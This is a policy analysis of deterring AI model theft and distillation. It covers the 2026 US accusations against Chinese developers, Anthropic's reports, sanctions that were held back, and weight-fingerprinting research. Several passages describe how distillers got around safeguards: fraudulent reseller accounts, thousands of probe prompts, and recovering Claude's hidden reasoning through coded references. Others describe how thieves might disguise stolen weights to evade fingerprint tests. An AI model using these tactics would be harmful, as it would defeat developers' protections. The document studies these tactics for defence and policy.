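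Researchers could use sealed indictments to test whether an accusation changes a government's behaviour. Prosecutors sometimes charge a hacker in secret and wait for the hacker to travel. The evidence against that hacker's group may be as strong as the evidence against a publicly named group, but the hacker's group does not know about it. If the named groups reduced their hacking and the others did not, publicity would probably be the reason. Prosecutors choose which charges to reveal, so the fairest comparisons would use charges that became public by chance, for example because a hacker was arrested on holiday abroad. There have been few such cases, and only the government knows about all of them.

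Researchers would also need a count of break-ins that does not depend on how well victims detect them. AI developers could place decoy files that look like model weights on their networks and record who tries to copy them. If they left the decoys unchanged for several years, a fall in attempts after a public accusation would be better evidence of deterrence than anything available now, although attempts might also fall because the spies had learned to recognise the decoys.

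Records from inside an intelligence service would be better still, because they could show that officials planned a theft, discussed the likely punishment and decided against it. Such records sometimes come out. In 2024 someone leaked internal messages and documents from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacks for the state. But a contractor's files mostly show the work it was hired to do, and a decision to leave a target alone would be in the files of the ministry that hired it.

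## The 2026 accusations that Chinese firms copied American models

In 2026, American AI companies and then the American government publicly accused Chinese developers of building their models partly by distilling American ones. Nobody has publicly accused a state of stealing a frontier model's weights, so these cases are the closest evidence of what an accusation can achieve in AI.

Distillation is much easier to trace than weight theft. A distiller has to send a model huge numbers of questions through the developer's own systems, which can record them, whereas someone who copies weights tries to leave no record. The accused companies also have foreign customers and investors, so they should fear sanctions more than a spy agency would. But a distilled model only imitates the original, and the damage is harder to measure, so Washington has less reason to punish distillers than it would have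 to punish a state for stealing the weights.

### Whether distillation is theft

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and some distil their competitors' models too. Elon Musk testified in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to at least some extent, and that AI companies generally do this to one another. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the method is legitimate but objected to companies using it covertly and on an industrial scale. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, so the Chinese companies it accused went through resellers that run thousands of fake accounts.

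Bahrad Sokhansanj of the Institute for Law and AI argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) that even this is not theft of a model. Copyright covers a developer's code, which the distiller never sees, but it does not cover answers that no human wrote. Distillation does not by itself copy a patented invention. Claude's answers are not a trade secret, because anyone with an account can get them.

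Distillers usually break the developer's terms of service, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that using permitted access for a forbidden purpose does not by itself break the main American hacking law. Sokhansanj thinks prosecutors would have a better case against a distiller that used false identities or other people's passwords to get back in after a developer had cut it off. Sokhansanj therefore argues that governments should go after the fraud without turning a model's answers into a new kind of property.

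Part of this argument now looks weaker. Sokhansanj conceded in July that the trade secret claim would be different if distillers could get a model's complete private reasoning, but saw no evidence that they had. Two months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described Moonshot and DeepSeek doing this. Claude writes out its reasoning before it answers. Anthropic withholds the full text from customers but gives them a coded reference that later requests can use to retrieve it. According to Anthropic, the two companies saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning. Anthropic also said that the resellers used stolen credit cards and access keys. No court has tested these claims, but the conduct they describe is closer to theft than asking a public chatbot a lot of questions.

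The dispute over whether to call distillation "theft" matters more for persuading other countries than for punishing anyone. The Commerce Department can put a company on the Entity List without showing that it stole anything. But a government that wants allies to treat distillation as theft has to explain why American companies do it too, and why the firms complaining about it trained on other people's writing. Fortune pointed out that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case.

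DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not publicly replied when TechInformed covered Anthropic's first accusation. Chinese experts later responded in Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026), calling the claims groundless and crediting China's progress to its broad market, infrastructure and long-term support for science and technology. They discussed American motives at length but did not address the account records.

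### From the first disclosure to the held-back blacklist

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in a memo on 12 February. On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

Anthropic had unusually good evidence of who was responsible. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched data in Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax switch nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. But Anthropic did not publish the records, so the public has to trust its account.

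In April the White House issued a memorandum warning of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" from China. The same month the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act without objection. The bill would authorise sanctions on distillers and create a public list of them.

On 10 June Anthropic told two senators that people linked to Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). A week later it emerged that a committee of US government departments had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other firms to the Entity List, according to a Reuters report cited in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The Trump administration had held off on this penalty to avoid more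 friction with Beijing.

The committee decided in 2025, before any of the 2026 accusations, and American officials' complaint about DeepSeek was that it had helped China's military and intelligence services. So the administration was not deciding whether to punish distillation. The episode is still good evidence about r, the chance that punishment follows identification, because the government had a penalty ready for the best-known of the accused companies and still had not used it after four months of accusations.

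The Chinese government could read the same report. In Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), a Chinese professor called the pause "a positive signal" for US-China relations. After June, a Chinese developer had reason to lower its estimate of r. Earlier in June, however, the Defense Department had added Alibaba to its list of companies linked to the Chinese military, though that list mainly affects business with the Pentagon.

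### Bessent's threat and what came of it

On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Five days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration would examine Chinese open-weight models for stolen intellectual property and could impose sanctions if it found any (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). The next day a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable, Anthropic's most capable publicly available model, to build K3 (Johnson, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, 2026).

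Bessent also claimed in July that "watermarks" had turned up, presumably in Chinese models. To engineers, a watermark is a pattern that a developer plants on purpose. For example, a developer can make its model favour certain words too slightly for readers to notice, but enough for a statistical test to detect. A second model trained on enough of the first model's output may acquire the same preference. Finding such a pattern in K3 would be strong evidence of distillation, and because Moonshot published the weights, outsiders could repeat the test if the American developer explained how to run it.

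People also use the word loosely for accidental traces, such as a Chinese model that calls itself Claude. These traces are much weaker evidence, because the internet is full of Claude's answers and any developer that trains on web pages will train on some of them.

Bessent's meaning is unclear, but it seems more likely that he used "watermark" in the loose sense. Anthropic said in its two disclosures that it identified the distillers from internet addresses, account data and patterns in the requests. It did not mention a planted mark. Neither kind of watermark would show that anyone had copied a model's weights.

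No sanction for distillation appears to have followed by early December. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that no Chinese developer had been added to the Entity List over distillation. The bill does not seem to have become law either. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it on 15 November.

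Concern about trade, which kept the United States from sanctioning China's Ministry of State Security in 2025, probably explains some of this. In July the two governments were planning talks on AI for September. American businesses also like Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, so sanctions on Moonshot could hurt the Americans who use K3. Sanctions on a ministry that ran stolen weights in secret would not have that effect.

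何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports that critics object to the bill's definition of distillation, which depends heavily on whether someone broke a company's terms of service. Each company writes its own terms and can change them at any time. The public list might also rest on what AI companies tell the government, without independent checks, so the critics want Congress to require a published summary of the evidence against each company named. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, describes a bipartisan bill from October that would instead develop federal guidance to help companies block distillers. That would be denial, and it would not require naming anyone.

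### The September advisory as public evidence

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, published a joint advisory on distillation. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy. They thought the Chinese government likely knew about it. That is a fairly weak claim about the state, because China pledged in 2015 not to knowingly support theft, and knowing about a company's conduct falls short of supporting it.

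Three agencies backed the advisory, but some of its details are inconsistent. It dates DeepSeek's distillation of twelve American models to between late 2024 and mid-2025 and says DeepSeek used the results to train its R1 and V3 models. But DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025.

| American model on the DeepSeek list | Released | Could it have helped train the original V3 or R1? | Was it out by mid-2025? |
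|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | Barely |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

Most of the listed models came out too late to have contributed to the original V3 or R1. They could have contributed to later versions, since DeepSeek kept updating both models and did not release V3.2 until December 2025. But DeepSeek could not have distilled Sonnet 4.5 by the middle of 2025, as the agencies claim, because Sonnet 4.5 had not yet been released. The simplest explanation is that the agencies combined evidence from a longer period and got the end date wrong. They also list "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", names that OpenAI did not use, though it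 has sold models with similar names.

Parts of the case against Moonshot are also odd. The agencies list GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, but OpenAI published that model's weights for anyone to use. They also say Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, only five weeks before K3 appeared. That would have been enough time for some final fine-tuning, but hardly for the main training of such a large model.

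Anthropic's own report that month only partly supports the charge. Its account of Moonshot mentions Claude Opus, a less capable line of models, but not Fable. Anthropic reported that one distillation case involved a Fable or Mythos model (Mythos is its most restricted line), and the only attempt on Fable it described was by Z.AI. The agencies may have had evidence that Anthropic left out, but outsiders cannot tell.

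These mistakes do not make the main accusation doubtful. Anthropic named five of the same six companies, leaving out StepFun and adding Xiaomi and SenseTime, and gave much more detail about how they worked. The two sources are not fully independent, because Anthropic shares what it finds with the authorities. The errors matter mostly because they make it harder to persuade people who were undecided. An official in Brazil who wanted to know whether DeepSeek had done what the Americans claimed could check the dates in an afternoon, and might then wonder whether the other claims were accurate.

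The agencies made three immediate recommendations, none of which was a punishment. They advised American companies to detect distillers, share intelligence about them, and quietly alter the answers suspected distillers receive so that the data is less useful.

### What safeguards and chip limits did

Early attempts to block distillers went poorly. Banned accounts were replaced within hours, according to Just Security, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubted in July that the United States could stop distillation. One company sent Claude over 12,000 test requests, each using a different trick to extract the model's reasoning, then built a larger campaign around the few tricks that worked.

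Anthropic's later measures seem to have had more effect. It replaced Claude's visible reasoning with summaries, which are less useful for training. It also required some suspicious customers to prove their identity and built software to recognise distillers' requests. Anthropic reported that Z.AI (called Zhipu in China) tried to copy Fable's hacking skills and eventually gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model because they thought the protections were weaker.

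So the safeguards protected Fable, but some of the distillation moved to a competitor. When one developer blocks distillers, Chinese companies may still get much the same data elsewhere. For the country as a whole to benefit, American developers would need similar safeguards, which is a reason for the intelligence sharing that the agencies recommended.

Even so, Reuters reported in late November that safeguards against distillation had helped delay Z.AI's next model. An American rule that took effect on 19 November threatened further delay by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. These companies had been renting chips abroad that they could not import. Press reports citing unnamed sources said that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to such rented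 chips.

This is better evidence for denial than anything in 2026 is for punishment. Z.AI's delay has a plausible mechanism, and two months earlier Anthropic had described the company struggling with Anthropic's safeguards. But safeguards were only one cause of the delay, and nobody outside Z.AI knows how much of it they explain. Moonshot's longer gap is a forecast from people who might want the rule relaxed. Comparing denial with punishment is also unfair in one respect, because the government used safeguards and chip limits but only talked about sanctions. Threats without punishment had little visible effect in 2026, but the effect of an actual listing remains unknown.

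The chip rule is denial rather than punishment, even though it hurts Chinese companies. A company cannot regain access to chips by giving up distillation, so the rule fails Schelling's test that a threatened harm should not come if the target refrains. The rule may even make distillation more attractive, since a company can use American computing power through Claude's answers without owning any chips. Anthropic argues that limits on chips also limit distillation, because distilling on a large scale takes advanced chips. Both effects are probably real, because a company needs chips to train on millions of answers, but far fewer than it would need to work out what they contain on its own.

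Attribution was useful for denial. Banning accounts one at a time did little because the resellers kept opening more, so Anthropic tries to work out which organisation is behind a group of accounts and act against all of them together. It can do this without making anything public. However, when Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. Knowing the culprit therefore only helps if the developer has found most of the accounts.

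A partly effective defense also helps more against distillation than against weight theft. A distiller needs a steady supply of the model's answers, so a developer who blocks half of them halves the distiller's training data. A thief needs only one complete copy of the weights to have the whole model.

### Why the rise in exchanges does not settle the matter

In September Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges by Chinese companies since its public accusation in February, compared with 16 million before it. That is about twelve times as many, but the totals may not be comparable because Anthropic's figures for individual companies cover very different periods.

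| Company | Reported in February | Reported in September | Period of the September figure | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.AI | Not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
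| Xiaomi | Not named | 0.4 million | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | – | – |

Alibaba accounts for about four-fifths of the September total, but Anthropic had not accused it in February, so its traffic can't show whether the February accusation deterred the companies it named. Of those companies, Moonshot's and DeepSeek's figures rose a great deal, and DeepSeek's covers just two weeks. There is no figure for MiniMax, which had by far the largest in February. According to Anthropic, MiniMax had set up a reseller through a shell company, offering only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect other customers' exchanges. MiniMax may have distilled as much as before by a route that is not counted.

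Detection probably improved as well. Anthropic strengthened its software for recognising distillation and got better at connecting accounts to companies, so some of the increase may be traffic it would have missed in February. The same problem makes it hard to count Chinese and Russian break-ins, but Anthropic is counting inside its own systems and could in principle correct for it.

The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of what a company gained. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own models'. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days and kept at least some of them for training. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, so it could train on Claude's answers without sending Claude any questions.

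Alibaba's case is the best evidence that an accusation failed to stop the copying. The 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in June took place between 22 April and 5 June, at about 640,000 a day. Anthropic counted 151 million for May to July. Even if all of the first 28.8 million happened after the start of May, more than 122 million came in the eight weeks after 5 June. That is about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the earlier rate. Anthropic wrote to the senators on 10 June and the accusation became public later that month, so Alibaba apparently continued after it was accused. Better detection could explain some of the rise, but detection would have had to improve greatly to explain all of it.

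Anthropic could run a fairer test if it has kept its old records. It could apply its current detection software to all of 2026 and calculate each company's exchanges per day, and their share of all Claude traffic, before and after it first named the company. Because it named companies in February, June and September, it could compare those already accused with those not yet accused. If traffic from DeepSeek and Moonshot grew as fast as Alibaba's between February and June, naming them probably made no difference. If it grew more slowly, naming them may have restrained them.

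The test would also need records from OpenAI and Google, since a company that stopped using Claude might have switched to their models. It would also have to separate the effect of being named from the effect of being blocked. Anthropic usually names and blocks a company at about the same time, so the most useful records would come from another American developer whose safeguards had not changed when Anthropic made its accusation.

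A penalty might also come from Beijing rather than Washington. Among the customers whose questions Moonshot passed to Claude, Anthropic found someone probably connected to the Chinese army, who was analysing surveillance footage of a person in Chengdu. DeepSeek passed on working passwords for a Russian government database. If these claims are right, the two companies sent their own side's secrets to an American competitor, which gives Beijing a better reason to punish them than Washington has. A Chinese penalty for careless handling of data would not deter a ministry from stealing weights, but it could make companies more wary of distilling American models by passing customers' questions to them.

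## What proof adds when theft is already presumed

Most officials who follow AI already assume that China and other states are trying to steal frontier weights. If an American developer proved that a Chinese model descended from its own, few of these officials would be surprised. The proof would matter only if it changed what somebody did, for example by persuading a president who had been too unsure to punish the thief or an ally who had doubted the accusation.

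Proof can still add something, because governments punish particular acts, and a presumption that a state habitually steals doesn't establish that it committed a given theft. An official can be 95 per cent sure that Chinese intelligence targets American AI companies but only 40 per cent sure that it has a copy of one particular model. A fingerprint match would remove much of the doubt about that model.

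### What a match shows

A match shows that one model descends from another. Before training, developers fill a model with random numbers. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) defines two models as related if their weights go back to the same random numbers, even if one has since trained on trillions more word fragments. Models that started from different random numbers are unrelated, however similar their training data. A test of the weights can therefore tell theft from distillation, since a new model trained on Claude's answers starts from its own random numbers.

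Their test starts with the table in which a model stores a list of numbers for each word fragment in its vocabulary. A thief can rotate or shuffle the numbers in these lists, and adjust the rest of the model to fit, without changing any of its answers. Zhang and Goldstein therefore calculate the rotation that best lines up the two models' tables. For unrelated models, this rotation is effectively random. For related models, it is close to no rotation or to a plain shuffle, because rotating the whole model would not improve its answers, so further training does not tend to rotate it. If each list contains 4,096 numbers, their formula implies that chance could explain an alignment of up to about 6 per cent of the maximum, but not one of 7 per cent.

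The best tests make few mistakes on public models. Zhang and Goldstein compared five methods, setting each to wrongly match 1 per cent of unrelated pairs. The weakest identified 37 per cent of related pairs, three identified at least 94 per cent, and their own identified all of them. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) likewise found every related pair among 210 pairs of open models. These results may overstate the tests' accuracy against a thief, though. Zhang and Goldstein's comparison used LeafBench, whose 149 models, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), derive from base models of 1.1 to 14 billion parameters, far below frontier size. None of the 149 had the more elaborate internal disguises that a thief might try, and Zhang and Goldstein accept that some combinations of disguises could fool their method. A thief can also add layers to the model, and according to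 *FNF* (2026), most fingerprinting methods stop working when the copy's structure differs from the original's.

An accuser can also manipulate some tests to make unrelated models look related. HuRef, which identified 94 per cent of related models in the comparison, depends partly on text that the tester feeds in. *SELF* (2025) chose this text carefully and raised the measured similarity of two unrelated models from 28 to 95 per cent without altering either model. A government accused on the basis of such a test could reasonably object. Methods that use only the weights avoid this particular problem.

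But most of the accurate tests need both sets of weights. A state that runs its copy in a secret data centre will not hand it over, and the developer will not want to publish the original for others to check the result. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, describe a method that could get around the second problem, although they designed it for sorting public models. They reduce each main block of weights to one number, which gives seven numbers per layer, or 560 for a model with 80 layers. The long first stage of training largely fixes these numbers, and later training barely changes them. A developer could leave them in a sealed file with a trusted outsider before any theft. Opening the file afterwards would show that the developer had not invented them to match the suspected copy.

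Even a perfect match does not show who broke in, when, or on whose orders. The developer could learn more by planting a different mark in every copy it keeps and changing the marks regularly. A match would then show which data centre or partner had lost the weights and roughly when, so investigators would at least know whose access logs to read.

### When a match changes a government's decision

Suppose a government retaliates when it is at least 70 per cent sure who stole a model. It has a test that detects half of real thefts and never produces a false match. A match makes the government certain that the suspect is guilty. Finding no match makes it less sure, because a guilty suspect would have produced a match half the time.

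| Belief in guilt before the test | Belief if the test finds no match | Chance that a guilty state is punished without the test | Chance with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 43% | 0% | 50% |
| 80% | 67% | 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 82% | 100% | 100% |

If the government starts out 60 per cent sure, it would have done nothing without the test, so the test can only make punishment likelier. At 80 per cent, it would have retaliated anyway, but with the test half of guilty states escape because the test misses them. This is a simple example of the finding from formal models that seeking certainty can backfire. At 90 per cent, the test makes no difference to a guilty state. With these figures, the test helps a thief only if the government starts out between 70 and about 82 per cent sure.

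The fall from 80 to 67 per cent assumes that investigators tested the suspect's model and found nothing. If they never got access to it, they have learned very little and should still be about 80 per cent sure. Investigators of weight theft will usually lack that access, so a fingerprint is more likely to be useless than harmful.

The table also leaves out innocent suspects, who matter a good deal when everybody presumes the same culprit. Suppose Washington becomes 80 per cent sure that China is responsible whenever an American model is stolen. Without a test, it punishes China whether or not China did it, so stealing adds nothing to China's risk of punishment. With the test, China faces a 50 per cent chance of punishment if it stole the model and none if it didn't, so it has a reason not to steal. If a state rarely came under suspicion unless it had stolen something, the test would mostly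 help it get away with theft. With these numbers, the test strengthens deterrence if the state would face this much suspicion when innocent more than half as often as when guilty.

Proof might therefore make the most difference for the states that are usually suspected, partly because it can clear them. But this works only if the government is willing not to punish a state that has been cleared.

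If political concerns would stop a government from retaliating however confident it was of the theft, proof makes no difference. Worries about Beijing's reaction kept DeepSeek off the Entity List in June 2026, and a perfect fingerprint would not have eased them.

### Audiences that are not already convinced

A match has the most effect on people who were not already sure. If a test catches 99 per cent of copies and wrongly matches 1 per cent of unrelated models, a match will take an intelligence agency that was 90 per cent sure of a theft to 99.9 per cent, which will hardly change its advice. The same match will take an allied government that put the chance at 20 per cent to 96 per cent.

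That ally has to trust whoever ran the test. If it sees a one-in-five chance that the Americans rigged the result, the same match raises its confidence from 20 per cent to only 54. Letting the ally's own engineers repeat the test would help far more than halving the test's error rate, which would barely change the figure.

Proof might persuade allies to join sanctions if they had held back because they doubted the evidence. Allies that had held back to protect their exports would lose an excuse but could probably find another.

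Proof matters most in court, since a judge cannot convict a company just because its country is known for spying. A match could decide a civil case, where the developer would only have to show that copying was more likely than not. But the defendant would need assets or business within the court's reach, and foreign governments are usually immune. Proof matters less to customers than to courts. A business that uses a model because it is cheap may not care where it came from, but it will care if a court might order the supplier to switch it off.

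### Why leaders may prefer an open secret

Governments often tolerate secret operations that everyone involved knows about. Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, call such operations "implausibly deniable" and argue that they were common even at the height of the Cold War. In the 1980s, American senators toured the Afghan border to see a war the CIA was supposedly supporting in secret. In the 1960s, President Nasser of Egypt sent a Christmas card to the people running Britain's covert campaign against Egyptian interests in Yemen. British officials at the time distinguished "untraceable" operations, which nobody could prove, from "deniable" ones, which ministers would disown even if there was decent evidence against them.

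The victim may have its own reasons to go along with the pretence. Cormac and Aldrich draw on the political scientist Austin Carson, who argues that rivals sometimes practise "tacit collusion" over secrets because openness would pressure them to escalate. In February 2018, for example, dozens of Russians died fighting American-backed forces in Syria, and official silence about their identity helped to prevent a crisis.

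Washington and Beijing could treat a stolen model in the same way. American intelligence might know that China had it, Chinese leaders might know that the Americans knew, and both governments might prefer to say nothing so that trade talks could continue. A published fingerprint match would make that harder. Voters, reporters and members of Congress would all know about the theft, and each would know that the others knew, so the president would have to explain doing nothing. In Edwards and colleagues' blame game, this corresponds to a larger loss from staying silent.

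Publishing evidence of theft does not guarantee a political effect. As Egloff notes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, new information has political effects only when people collectively recognise that something has been exposed and make an issue of it. A table of correlations between weight matrices may need a good deal of help to get that attention. But while a government can classify an intercepted phone call, it cannot easily suppress evidence that anyone with the right skills can find by testing a model whose weights are public. If a thief released a stolen model, a developer or even a graduate student could force a dispute that both governments wanted to avoid.

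Joseph Brown and Tanisha Fazal point out in *#SorryNotSorry* that states accused of cyber operations typically neither confirm nor deny them. This helps keep a crisis stable while leaving open the possibility that the state did it, which may suit a government that wants to look capable. Exposure can even make a leader more popular. Cormac and Aldrich report that President Kennedy's approval rating rose to 82 per cent after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, because it made him look like someone who acted.

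Cormac and Aldrich write mainly about operations meant to change events abroad, some of which worked only because the target noticed them. A state that steals weights gains nothing from being noticed, so their work explains the victim's silence better than the thief's motives. Weight theft may also differ from these operations in its domestic politics. Duffield (2024) argues in *A narrative approach to analysis of covert action* that leaders use covert action to shape the stories believed by the people who keep them in power. A government that has presented a new AI model as a national triumph would not want those people to learn that it derives from stolen American weights. Proof of descent might embarrass such a government more than proof of an ordinary hack, because it would discredit the achievement as well as reveal a crime.

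### Two accusations that anyone could check

Two disputes over openly released models show how developers respond to evidence that their model was derived from someone else's. In May 2024 a small team that included Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. Users soon noticed how closely it resembled MiniCPM, an open model from Tsinghua University and a Chinese start-up. MiniCPM's developers had trained it to read rare ancient Chinese characters from scans they had not published. Zhang and Goldstein describe how testers showed such characters to Llama3-V and found that it could give the modern equivalents, which a team working independently had no obvious way to teach it. Within days, two members of the team apologised and the model was taken down.

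Huawei reacted very differently in July 2025, when a group calling itself HonestAGI accused it of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model released by Alibaba. The accusation appeared in a paper by Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. They measured how widely the weights varied in four parts of each layer, then compared across models how this variation changed from the first layer to the last. The patterns in Pangu and Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927, where 1 is a perfect match, while most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

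Huawei's laboratory replied the next day that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). But zhangxinyue (2025) reports that Huawei's published code still contained an Alibaba copyright notice, and ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025) notes that a former employee claimed Pangu had reused parts of Qwen. Huawei said it had used some open-source code and labelled it properly, which would explain the notice but not the similarity of the weights.

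The accusation also had weaknesses. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* describes the analysis as anonymous and says that it disappeared from GitHub, where the accusers had posted it. Critics thought the method was not sound enough to prove copying. The paper's broadest comparison covered only twelve models, too few to show how high the correlation between unrelated models can go, and some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9. The method has since identified 99 per cent of related models in Zhang and Goldstein's comparison, which makes the accusation more believable than it was in July 2025, but a good average record cannot settle a single disputed case. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the accusation.

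The evidence against the Stanford team was easier to understand, since anybody can see that a model recognises characters it should not be able to read. But the bigger difference was probably in the consequences of an admission. The students could protect their reputation by apologising quickly. Huawei was presenting Pangu as the first large model built entirely on its own Ascend chips, at a time when China badly wanted an alternative to Nvidia, so an admission would have damaged the case for the chips as well as the model. A government accused of stealing weights would have more at stake than Huawei, so it would have even less reason to admit it.

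Both original models were free to download, so nobody had to break in and the offence was mostly a failure to give credit. A match with a secret frontier model would be more serious, because nobody could have obtained its weights innocently. The accused state could still say that it had bought them from somebody or found them on a criminal forum. But even though outsiders could test both models in each of these disputes, Huawei still denied the charge and faced no obvious consequences.

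### The comparison with nuclear forensics

Governments have tried before to deter a secret act by promising to trace its source. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials worried that a state might give a nuclear weapon to terrorists and escape blame. Nuclear forensics partly addressed this worry, because the composition of the debris can help identify the reactor, enrichment plant or mine that the material came from.

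Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, argue that a state that gave terrorists a nuclear weapon could not expect to stay anonymous. They had no nuclear attacks to study, so they looked at ordinary terrorism. Investigators identify the group behind only 40 to 45 per cent of all attacks (Leah, 2013, *Article Review 25*), but about 73 per cent of those that kill at least 100 people. They identified the group behind 36 of the 37 attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or a major allied country. Tracing the group to a sponsor would then be fairly easy, because most groups have only one or two sponsors and Pakistan was the only sponsor of terrorism with enough material for a nuclear bomb.

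This supports the idea that victims of serious harm work harder to find the culprit, which is also Lindsay's argument about cyberattacks. But every attack in the data was impossible to miss, whereas a developer may never notice that its weights were stolen. The figures also show only how often investigators identified the terrorist group, and linking that group to a state depends on the short list of possible sponsors.

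Lieber and Press think the debate about nuclear attribution focuses too much on forensics. Investigators mostly solve terrorist attacks with intercepted calls, informers, routine police work and tips from allies. The same is probably true of stolen weights, since a spy who saw the order to steal a model could reveal who gave it, which can't be learned from a fingerprint.

Nuclear forensics traces debris to the state that made the material, which is the suspect. A weight fingerprint instead traces a model to the company that made it, which is the victim, and the suspect is whoever has the copy. A nuclear explosion also leaves debris to test, while a stolen model may never be found. Weight fingerprints have one advantage, which is that the developer already has the original model to compare with. Sceptics of nuclear forensics complain that it requires a library of other countries' materials,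 which is incomplete.

The largest difference is that a state that supplied a nuclear bomb could expect devastating retaliation. In the earlier illustration, a thief expected to gain $2.4 billion from a model, so even a certain penalty of $2 billion was not enough to deter it. Perfect forensics might therefore fail to deter the theft of weights. If the penalty were instead the destruction of the thief's government, which its leaders might count as a $10 trillion loss, a chance of punishment of about one in 4,000 would be enough. Even weak forensics could therefore deter a nuclear transfer.

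Fear on that scale also makes a victim more willing to act despite doubt. The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism* quotes Lieber and Press asking whether "lingering doubts about sponsorship" would stop Israel from retaliating against Iran after a nuclear attack by Hezbollah. In a discussion beneath their article *The Sham of All Fears*, a reader suggested that a guilty state might blame a rogue part of its own security services. Press replied that an adviser who proposed relying on this excuse would be hanged. A similar excuse might work well for stolen weights. A government could blame a contractor and promise an investigation, and a victim that wanted to avoid a trade war might be glad to accept the story.

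Some analysts are less confident than Lieber and Press, even about nuclear weapons. FPRI (2007), an American foreign policy institute, judged it uncertain whether attribution would deter and recommended a deliberately ambiguous public policy. According to FAS's *Nuclear Attribution and Hot Cognition*, an American intelligence workshop in 2009 concluded that investigators might be unable to reach a definitive answer. Leah points out that the material might come from an individual, such as the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, who sold nuclear technology abroad. The equivalent for weights would be an employee who copied a model and sold it to the highest bidder.

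### A mark the thief knows about

A mark in the weights can deter only a thief who expects somebody to find it and act on it. Lieber and Press criticise American officials for complaining in public about gaps in nuclear forensics, because this encourages enemies to think they could stay anonymous. AI developers have a similar reason to advertise their marks, but publishing the details would help a thief remove them. A developer could announce that its models carry marks, keep the method secret, and challenge outside experts to strip the marks from a smaller test model. If the experts failed, foreign intelligence services would have some reason to believe the announcement.

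Even if the thief believes the mark works, the mark might add little to the threat. Suppose the thief thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that outsiders will test its copy, a 95 per cent chance that the test will then work, and a 10 per cent chance that anyone will punish it after a match. The chance that the mark leads to punishment is then 1.9 per cent. With a penalty of $2 billion, the mark adds at most $38 million to the expected cost of stealing a model worth $5 billion.

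The mark could have a larger effect by changing how the thief uses the model. A state that feared a match would avoid publishing the weights or selling access to them, though it would still use the model in secret. If publication and sales made up $1 billion of the model's value and the theft had an even chance of success, giving them up would reduce the expected gain by $500 million, about thirteen times the effect of the threatened punishment.

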